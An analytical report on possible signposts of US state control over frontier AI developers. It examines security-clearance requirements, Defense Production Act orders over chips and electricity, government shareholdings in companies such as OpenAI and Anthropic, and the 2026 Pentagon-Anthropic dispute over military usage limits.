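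A government can also require vetting without coming close to controlling an industry. Dock workers in the United States need a federal security card to enter secure parts of a port unescorted, but the government does not run the shipping companies. The rules list the crimes that disqualify an applicant, allow appeals, and admit permanent residents and some other foreigners. A similar scheme for AI researchers would be ordinary regulation, even if it covered all 800. Officials deciding whether to grant a security clearance have much more discretion.

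The likelihood ratios here are rough guesses. A proposal to require security clearances for one cryptography team might have a ratio of 2, and an enforced requirement for such a team might have a ratio of 3. An enforced requirement for most frontier researchers would have a ratio nearer 10. Clearances for staff who serve government customers would have a ratio barely above 1.

### Does the queue give early notice?

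Whether this signpost gives early or late warning could depend on what uncleared staff may do during the eight-month wait for a Top Secret clearance. If they must stop work when the rule takes effect, control over staffing passes to the government that day, and the wave of new clearances comes months later. If they may keep working until officials decide, the first forced removal might come eight months after the rule, giving outsiders who knew of the rule that long to react.

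A surge of applications might be a sign even before an announcement, but the public statistics are too coarse to show it. The number of investigations pending at DCSA rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. The Performance Accountability Council attributes the rise to alerts from automated checks and to requests from the military and other agencies. The 480 applicants in the example would be about 0.3% of the 152,000. Figures for contractors alone are usually four to six months old when published, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), and they give average processing times, which would not identify a single company.

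Signs closer to the developers would be more useful. A company preparing for such a rule might start asking for American citizenship in advertisements for core research jobs. Clearance investigators interview colleagues and neighbours, so several hundred background checks in San Francisco at once would be hard to keep quiet. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, would probably have to warn investors about a rule that excluded a third of its researchers.

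These signs also appear when a developer is preparing to serve more government customers, so it matters which jobs require clearances. Serving those customers could explain clearances for sales engineers and support staff, but it would not easily explain them for most of the people who train the next model, especially if the company had no classified contract that required them.

In June, DCSA said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The September averages show no such speed for whole cases, and more than half of the wait for a Top Secret clearance comes after the investigation. But if clearance decisions also became faster, a broad rule would be easier to impose and outsiders would have less warning of it.

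## Emergency orders over computing power

Even a developer that can still choose its own projects and staff needs chips and electricity to train a model. This signpost is a government ordering suppliers to give chips, data-centre capacity or electricity to AI work it has chosen, ahead of existing customers. The work may be the government's own or that of a developer officials favour. An order counts only if the supplier could not lawfully refuse it and someone with an earlier claim on the capacity had to wait or go without.

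### Getting more capacity without displacing anyone

Governments can buy computing power as other customers do. A seller that is free to refuse still decides whom to serve, however large the contract. Faster permits for data centres and power stations add capacity without giving the government control over how the owners use it.

Subsidies are easier to mistake for the signpost because American officials often pay them under the Defense Production Act, the same law that contains the emergency powers. A headline about the president "invoking" the act may be about a grant. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes several payments from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, including up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired plants. Data centres may benefit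 from the extra electricity, but the payments don't delay any customer's order to make way for another's.

The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report to the government, without reassigning any chips, and President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials therefore can no longer use the act to take a company's chips, though Title I of the act still lets them decide which customers a company must serve first.

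A priority order works as follows:

1. An agency places an order that carries a rating, either "DO" or the more urgent "DX".
2. The supplier must accept it, with some exceptions. Under an Interior Department rule for energy orders, the supplier generally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Wilful violations are a crime.
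3. The supplier fills DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary ones. It has to postpone ordinary orders only if it would otherwise miss the date on a rated one.
4. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. A cloud company with a rated order could therefore also move ahead of other buyers of chips and transformers.
5. The government pays for what it receives. The displaced customers generally cannot win damages, because the act protects companies that obey it.

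Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. An allocation order for AI chips might reserve 30% of every large data centre for approved developers. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence. The president must also find that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in that market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

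The act also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies coordinate their work under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. Cloud companies could use one to share out scarce chips. The president must first find that there may be a threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made a finding in those terms on 11 June 2026, but it concerned munitions and supply chains. An agreement among AI companies would be an ambiguous sign, since they may join willingly or because officials have mentioned the compulsory powers.

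### An act about to expire

Most of the act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September, moved the date from 30 September. That was the third short extension in less than a year, and the act had lapsed in October and November 2025. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

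Another renewal of the Defense Production Act would be almost no evidence that control of AI is passing to the state, because Congress has extended the act more than 50 times since 1950, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. An amendment that named computing power would be stronger evidence.

The main bill to amend the act, H.R. 7688, would narrow Title I. The president can currently use priority orders whenever he thinks them necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he could use them only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. Representative Warren Davidson also offered the text of H.R. 7688 as an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 (2026),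 the House's annual defence bill.

The new limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. An energy emergency is already in force, and the Interior Department cited it as a reason for issuing its rule without first asking for public comment.

### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of a separate law, the Federal Power Act of 1935, lets the energy secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war, or when something such as a shortage or a sudden rise in demand causes an emergency. An order that might conflict with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

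In May 2025 the Energy Department used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running just before it was due to close, and later renewed the order. Officials have cited growing demand from data centres as one reason the country needs such plants, but these orders supply the grid as a whole and don't assign electricity to a chosen customer. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department allowed the Texas grid operator to require data centres to use their backup generators to help other customers.

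An order would meet the definition if it cut electricity to some users so that a particular AI data centre could keep running. The utility could plausibly object on legal grounds, because federal law mostly leaves the regulation of retail electricity sales to the states. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, because Congress has designated energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I.

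| Power | What officials can do with it | Known use for AI by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Move a defence order ahead of ordinary orders | Regular use for defence software and IT services, but no public case of displaced AI customers |
| Allocation | Divide materials, services or facilities among users | Discussed only |
| Subsidies and purchases | Pay companies to expand supply | Grid and power-plant projects that may help data centres |
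| Information gathering | Make companies report | Reports from developers under the 2023 order, since revoked |
| Voluntary agreements | Let competitors coordinate | Discussed only |
| Emergency electricity orders | Direct generation and delivery | Plants kept open partly because of data-centre demand |

### A rated order for 30,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips and has committed 90,000 of them to customers. The government places a rated order for the use of 30,000. The company supplies 10,000 from its idle stock and takes the other 20,000 from its customers, who lose about 22% of what it had promised them. An order for 10,000 chips would not have met the definition, because the idle stock would have covered it and no customer would have lost anything.

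Ordinary customers lose a larger share if other customers already hold rated orders, because a new order of the same rank does not displace those. If existing rated orders cover 25,000 of the committed chips, the 20,000 must come from the remaining 65,000, and ordinary customers lose about 31% of their chips.

A rated order specifies what the government must receive but usually leaves the supplier to decide which ordinary customers to postpone. The supplier could spread the loss evenly or put all of it on one developer. If the order took 20,000 chips and they all came from a developer renting 40,000, a 90-day training run might take 180 days, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. The state would have changed what the developer could train, even though the order went only to the supplier.

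The purpose of the order also matters. An intelligence agency that takes the 30,000 chips to run an existing model is acting like a customer with priority. If officials give the chips to one developer to train its next model, they are deciding which company gets to build one. As a rough guess, the likelihood ratio is about 2 for an order that displaces customers for the government's own computing, and may be nearer 10 for an order that divides capacity among developers.

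How much warning outsiders get depends on which chips the order covers. In jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former member of a frontier laboratory's technical staff estimates that changing which customers receive chips first would take months or years to have an effect, but that the government could repurpose an existing data centre within weeks. Rated orders are normally private contracts, so the first public sign might be a cloud company warning investors or a developer complaining about a delayed model. The president's finding that chips are scarce and critical could be an earlier sign if the government published it.

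### Can a law about supply change a model?

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials said the act would let them use the software even if the company didn't agree, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

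*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government's authority depends on what it demands. If it wants the ordinary product sooner, well-settled law would require Anthropic to put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers'. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, and the dispute was over how it could use the model.

The government could also demand the same model without the contractual limits on its use. It could argue that this is the same product, since the weights and abilities don't change. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, so the government would be demanding something the company doesn't sell to anyone.

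The Commerce Department's rules give Anthropic some support, because a supplier may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can override both protections. Rozenshtein considers the question contested and thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. However, officials have barely used that power since the Korean War, and a court might decide that "conditions" covers matters such as quantity and timing but not what the buyer may use a service for.

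The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. The government has an argument here too, because the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Some federal agencies also hold that the act can force companies to accept orders for products they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, objects that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, as when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

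Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that safety training shapes how the whole model reasons, so removing it would produce a fundamentally different system. This is a technical reason to treat a retrained model as a new product, though it may not apply to every change. Anthropic had already tuned a version called Claude Gov for national security work, with fewer restrictions than the civilian model, which suggests that some changes are part of its normal business. But removing safeguards that the company refuses to remove for anyone is harder to describe as an existing service.

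The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. Anthropic could also claim that training a model expresses the company's values and that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to express others. Courts have not settled that question.

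Lee and colleagues also state the Pentagon's case, which is that Congress, the courts and the military chain of command are supposed to decide what the armed forces may do, and that a software supplier has no democratic mandate to overrule them. This is a good argument for letting elected officials set the limits on military AI, but it doesn't show that the 1950 act gave the president power over a model's design. Lee and colleagues also cite the Supreme Court's Youngstown decision of 1952, which stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Youngstown would matter most if a court first found that the act did not cover the demand.

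The act probably lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' and probably doesn't let it order retraining. Whether the government can use the act to remove terms of use is uncertain. The company had not given in to the threat, but the administration apparently dropped it within days in favour of a supply-chain-risk designation, as Lawfare reported, so no court had to decide these questions.

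Carrying out the threat would not necessarily have met this signpost's definition either. If no other customer had lost capacity, the order would have let the government decide how the AI was used, but Anthropic and its cloud suppliers would still have decided who got computing power. The threat does show that officials were willing to consider using the act's compulsory powers against a developer.

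### The spy agencies that ran short of chips

If the US government took control of computing power, its intelligence agencies, which were short of it in May 2026, would probably benefit early. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a republished New York Times article, reported that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed Congress's consent, and was moving $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner.

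The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model as a partial workaround, since Mythos could also run on older chips. The contract that Anthropic and the government were then finalizing left out the "any lawful use" wording the Pentagon had demanded in February, so the agency was getting access by accepting some of the developer's limits.

The shortage is evidence against a transfer of control, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The government has to pay for rated orders, so its request to Congress for money doesn't prove that officials had decided against using the act. They may also have used priority ratings without announcing it.

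Commandeering commercial chips might not have helped much. The agencies' networks are physically separate from the internet, and the new chips need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity, so companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre for classified work. A rated order could have put the agencies ahead of other buyers for new equipment, but they would still have needed new secure sites to house it. The agencies had also budgeted too little for modern facilities in earlier years. The episode therefore suggests poor planning at least as much as respect for private customers.

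A better test will come when the secure buildings are ready but the chips are not yet available. If the government then waits its turn for them, that will be good evidence that cloud companies still decide whom to serve.

### Who owns the computing power

Companies owned 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The total computing power of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of public-sector clusters grew 1.8-fold. If both rates continued for another year, the private share would reach about 86%.

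Government spending is unlikely to reverse this soon. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for AI over the twelve years to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. The spy agencies' $9 billion would be about 3% of that private investment.

Governments can give orders over privately owned computing power, and this is easier when a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through five American companies, although some of the chips are in other countries, whose governments might object. Some developers mainly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so an order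 to a cloud company could affect a developer that owns few chips.

A rated order does not change who owns the chips, so it would not show up in these shares. The fraction of privately owned capacity that companies must devote to government-chosen work would be more useful, but nobody publishes it. If cloud companies disclosed that compulsory orders had displaced even 5% of their commitments for several months, that would be a clear signpost.

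A rise in the public share could mean only that governments had bought more chips, but it would be suspicious if their budgets could not explain it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Raising the public share from 20% to 30% of that total would mean shifting the equivalent of 2 million H100s from private to public control. At an assumed $20,000 each, those chips would cost $40 billion. If the share rose that much within a year and no government had published spending near that scale, the most likely explanations would be secret purchases or the takeover of existing data centres.

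## Government shareholdings in AI companies

Owning shares would give a state a position inside an AI developer, whereas reallocating chips only influences the developer from outside. In June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agree, both wanted the American public to own part of the leading AI developers.

Whether a government gains control over an AI developer by buying its shares depends on the terms. The signpost is therefore a government obtaining, through shares or an agreement attached to them, the right to decide or block something the developer does with its models.

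### Profits, votes and vetoes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's profits and a vote, mainly on who sits on the board. A non-voting share gives only the claim on profits. A warrant lets its holder buy shares later at a price agreed now, and carries no votes until the holder uses it. A golden share may pay nothing and have no resale value, but it lets its holder veto specified decisions.

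Some investors also get a seat on the board. One director can't outvote the rest, and American law requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, not whoever appointed them. A government might still want the seat because directors see the company's plans long before outsiders do.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Insiders own 20 that carry ten votes each, and the other 80 carry one vote each, for a total of 280 votes. The state receives five of the one-vote shares and, separately, a golden share that lets it veto any sale or relocation of the company.

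| Holding | Share of profits | Share of votes | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' 20 shares | 20% | 71.4% | None |
| State's 5 shares | 5% | 1.8% | None |
| Everyone else's 75 shares | 75% | 26.8% | None |
| State's golden share | 0% | 0% | Sale or relocation |

The insiders win every vote, however the state votes its five shares. But the golden share, which is worth nothing, lets the state block a sale that all the other shareholders want. It doesn't let the state make the company do anything new, so officials who want a particular model trained can use the veto over sales only to bargain.

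Even a much larger stake might not give the state control. With 50 of the one-vote shares, it would get half the profits but only 18% of the votes. If it instead took half of every holder's shares, including the insiders', it would get half the profits and half the votes.

### What Washington and Beijing have obtained

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The terms of these stakes vary widely, as three of the American deals and one older Chinese holding show.

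| Company | Financial interest | Formal say |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9%, plus a warrant for up to 5% more | No board seat; the government votes with the board on most matters |
| US Steel, June 2025 | None | Vetoes over some plant closures, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and cutting promised investment; one director |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | About 15% if the Pentagon converts its preferred shares and uses its warrant | Mostly through purchase contracts |
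| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, April 2021 | 1% | One of three board seats |

The US government bought its Intel shares for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded the chipmaker but not yet paid out. It promised to vote with Intel's board, so the directors can count on a tenth of the votes if other shareholders oppose them. The government also holds a warrant to buy more shares, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip factories falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling the factories without forbidding a sale.

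The government's stake in Intel looks more like a result of its power over the company than a source of it. Officials had other ways to put pressure on Intel. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, though Tan kept his job.

US Steel accepted the golden share to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A few months later, US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive and said the administration would use its veto. The company reversed its decision. The episode meets Dahl's test of power, although the government had no financial interest in the company.

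MP Materials mines rare earths, the metals used in magnets for missiles and electric motors. Along with buying shares, the Pentagon guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised that every magnet from a planned factory would have a buyer. These guarantees would give the company strong reasons to please the Pentagon even if the Pentagon owned no shares.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the closest of the four to a frontier developer because it builds the Doubao models. A company owned by Chinese state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, holds the 1% stake. TikTok has said the arrangement exists to satisfy Chinese media licensing rules and has no effect abroad. It is hard to tell how much the board seat adds, because Chinese officials could already direct the company in other ways.

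### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI seems to have raised the idea of a government stake in an AI developer before politicians took it up publicly. It had approached the White House by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Deutscher cites. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI.

On 2 June Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares instead of cash. The shares would go to a public fund, and Americans would get dividends, voting rights and representation on the companies' boards.

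Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Stan (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that no legal mechanism for this existed. Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea on 22 June.

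On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. The government would pay no cash and would hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Other developers might also give up 5%. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

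The government's earlier stakes in Intel and US Steel were easier to arrange because it owed Intel grants that it could exchange for shares, and US Steel needed approval for a merger. OpenAI also needed official goodwill, since on the day of the report it was still waiting for approval to launch GPT-5.6 widely. The talks were already a year old, so this can't explain why they began, but it may have affected how much the company was willing to offer.

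OpenAI may also have hoped to avoid losing a larger share to the government. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the government would nationalize their companies. A company that offers 5% because it fears losing 50% is responding to state power even if nobody has threatened it. No public evidence shows that this was OpenAI's reason.

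Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic has discussed a government stake in the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relays a Reuters report from early July, in which one unnamed source said there had been no such talks. But in June the policy analyst Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited reports of preliminary discussions between officials and developers, including Anthropic, about the government either acquiring shares or sharing profits. Both accounts could be right if the talks with Anthropic covered only profits.

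By early December neither the administration nor any of these developers had announced an agreed stake. In October Anthropic had committed 5% of its shares to a fund of its own, which lets it share some of its gains without a government stake. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, about 20% of its shares would go to the public good altogether. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it decides how to spend the money.

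### What a public stake in Anthropic would buy

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, so a government fund could now buy some. Five per cent of the company would cost roughly $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November, but would give the fund very little power.

A government that bought all of Anthropic's ordinary shares would still be outvoted by the seven founders in a general shareholder vote. A company belonging to the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of that vote and no claim on profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%.

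Two of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock, but their shares carry no general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). About a third of the company's stock is non-voting, and a 5% stake held in ordinary shares would carry slightly less than 4% of the general vote. Google and other suppliers also have contractual rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

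The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

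An agreement that let officials name three of the five trustees would therefore be much stronger evidence of a transfer of control than officials buying a fifth of the stock. Sanders's tax would face the same obstacle. If Anthropic paid it in ordinary shares, the founders would keep their majority unless the law also rewrote the company's charter, because new shares cannot dilute their 50.1%.

OpenAI is another case where a large stake brings limited control. Microsoft held 27% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*), but under that restructuring a non-profit foundation appoints the board. The government's proposed 5% would presumably have brought even less influence, unless it came with special rights.

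### Sharing the gains, or merging company and state

Supporters of public ownership want different things from it. Trump spoke mainly of Americans sharing the profits, while Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want public control. They argue that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, the government should take over the companies before they collapse, because their products would still be useful to the public. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like a water or electricity utility.

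That would clearly be a transfer of control, but it would happen only if the companies failed in the market. Anthropic, at least, seems far from failing, since it kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November. The plan would also give the models to whichever administration was in office, and Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to restrain that administration.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, attacked Senator Sanders's bill on the morning of 5 June, a few hours before Trump endorsed the general idea. Sacks wrote that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control.

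Thierer's broader argument covers small stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalization, as well as full takeovers. He argues that any government that co-owns AI systems will have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches they should pursue, and that these political choices would replace competition. If the aim is to share wealth or reduce risk, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

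This argument is convincing for a takeover but weaker for a passive stake. A fund that held 5% of every large developer and never voted wouldn't have to choose between technical approaches. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and people don't generally think Norway runs those companies. Foreign states have already invested in frontier developers. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, bought into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought into Anthropic in 2025.

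Unlike those investors, the American government also regulates the companies, which gives the critics a better argument. Suppose that in June 2026 it had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic. The directive that took Fable 5 offline would have helped a company in which the government had a stake worth over $40 billion. Even if officials had acted purely for security reasons, Anthropic would have had reason to be suspicious. Equal stakes in all existing developers would reduce this problem but leave out new companies.

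A stake could also weaken the state's control over releases by making officials less willing to overrule a developer. If blocking a launch cut OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% public holding would lose about $850 million. An administration that had promised voters a dividend from AI might hesitate to block the launch or impose costly safety rules.

### Terms that would make a stake telling

The government can control a developer's decisions without owning a stake. In 2026 it had Fable 5 withdrawn, delayed the wide launch of GPT-5.6 and very probably obtained a pause in cryptography research, though it had no known shares in either company. Owning a stake does not guarantee control, as the examples of Intel and of Anthropic's largest investors show. Full ownership normally would, because it includes the right to decide whatever contracts leave open, but no developer or administration official is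 known to have proposed it.

The details of a deal matter more than its size:

- **The decisions it covers.** A veto over moving the headquarters is ordinary industrial policy. A veto over releases, customers, permitted uses or the custody of model weights would itself transfer a decision right.
- **The person who uses it.** The US Steel golden share gives its powers to Trump while he is president and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. An independent fund with published voting rules would be less open to political use.
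- **Access to information.** A director or observer who learns about unreleased models gives the state only visibility, though that makes later intervention easier.
- **How the company came to agree.** A stake that a developer offers during a dispute over a launch suggests that officials already had power over it.

As a rough guess, a passive government stake has a likelihood ratio barely above 1 as evidence that control is passing to the state, because governments also buy shares to make money, pursue industrial policy or please voters. A board seat with access to research plans might have a ratio of 2. A golden share covering releases or military uses would have a ratio nearer 10, since an investor interested only in profits would have little reason to ask for one.

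Large holdings in listed companies are hard to hide, because American rules make companies disclose anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Side agreements are easier to hide. US Steel's public charter lists the government's vetoes, but the parties have not published the full national security agreement behind them. If Washington takes 5% of a developer, the announcement will probably give the value of the shares, but outsiders may have to wait for a dispute like the one over US Steel's Granite City plant to learn what else the government obtained.

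## Military command of AI systems

Armed forces can gain power over an AI model without owning any part of the company that built it. The signpost is that officers or defence officials make decisions the developer used to make, such as which uses to allow, how the model behaves or what to build next, and the developer has no practical way to refuse. Heavy military use does not count by itself, because armed forces can use a model widely without having any say over how it is designed.

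### From customer to commander

Several steps lie between a military buying a model and commanding its developer. The table shows who, at each step, can refuse a use, change the model or switch it off.

| Step | Who can refuse a use | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military buys a service under the vendor's limits | Vendor or military | Vendor | Vendor or military |
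| It wins "any lawful use" terms | Military only, within the law | Vendor | Military, or a vendor willing to break the contract |
| It runs the model on a classified network | As the contract provides, but the vendor cannot check | Vendor, by supplying a new version | Military |
| It holds the weights and may retrain them | Military | Military | Military |
| Officers direct what the developer builds | Military | Military, using the developer's staff | Military |

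A military can take these steps in a different order, because the terms of a contract don't depend on where the computers are. For example, Anthropic's Claude was running on classified networks while the company's own limits still applied.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how little Anthropic could do to enforce those limits. Once the company supplies Claude Gov, its national security version of Claude, to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything.

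The vendor keeps some influence through training. A model may refuse certain requests because of its training, even if the contract permits every lawful use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The military also depends on the vendor for the next version. Nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement.

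Two fairly ordinary arrangements look like higher levels of military control. Claude Gov is a custom product, and making it did not give officers a say over Anthropic's main models. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so any army can keep and retrain those models without gaining power over the developers.

These likelihood ratios are rough guesses. A purchase or a classified deployment has a ratio barely above 1. "Any lawful use" terms might have a ratio of 1.5, and a military copy of unpublished weights, with the right to retrain them, might have a ratio of 3. Officers directing a developer's main models would have a ratio nearer 10.

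### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon and Anthropic were on good terms until late 2025. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

That autumn, while discussing a new military platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions. The company dropped all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

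Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's two limits, on surveillance and weapons, in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic limited surveillance uses because it thought AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address. It limited weapons uses because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons objection could disappear as models improve, but the surveillance objection would remain until lawmakers acted.

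Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the company's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down the missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the Pentagon had good reason to object to a phone call. But the short flight time is a reason to settle exceptions in advance, and the two sides were still exchanging draft wording.

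Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

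### The ultimatum and the order to stop

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might also, or instead, use the Defense Production Act, though its reach in such a case is uncertain. At the meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other vendors had never raised them.

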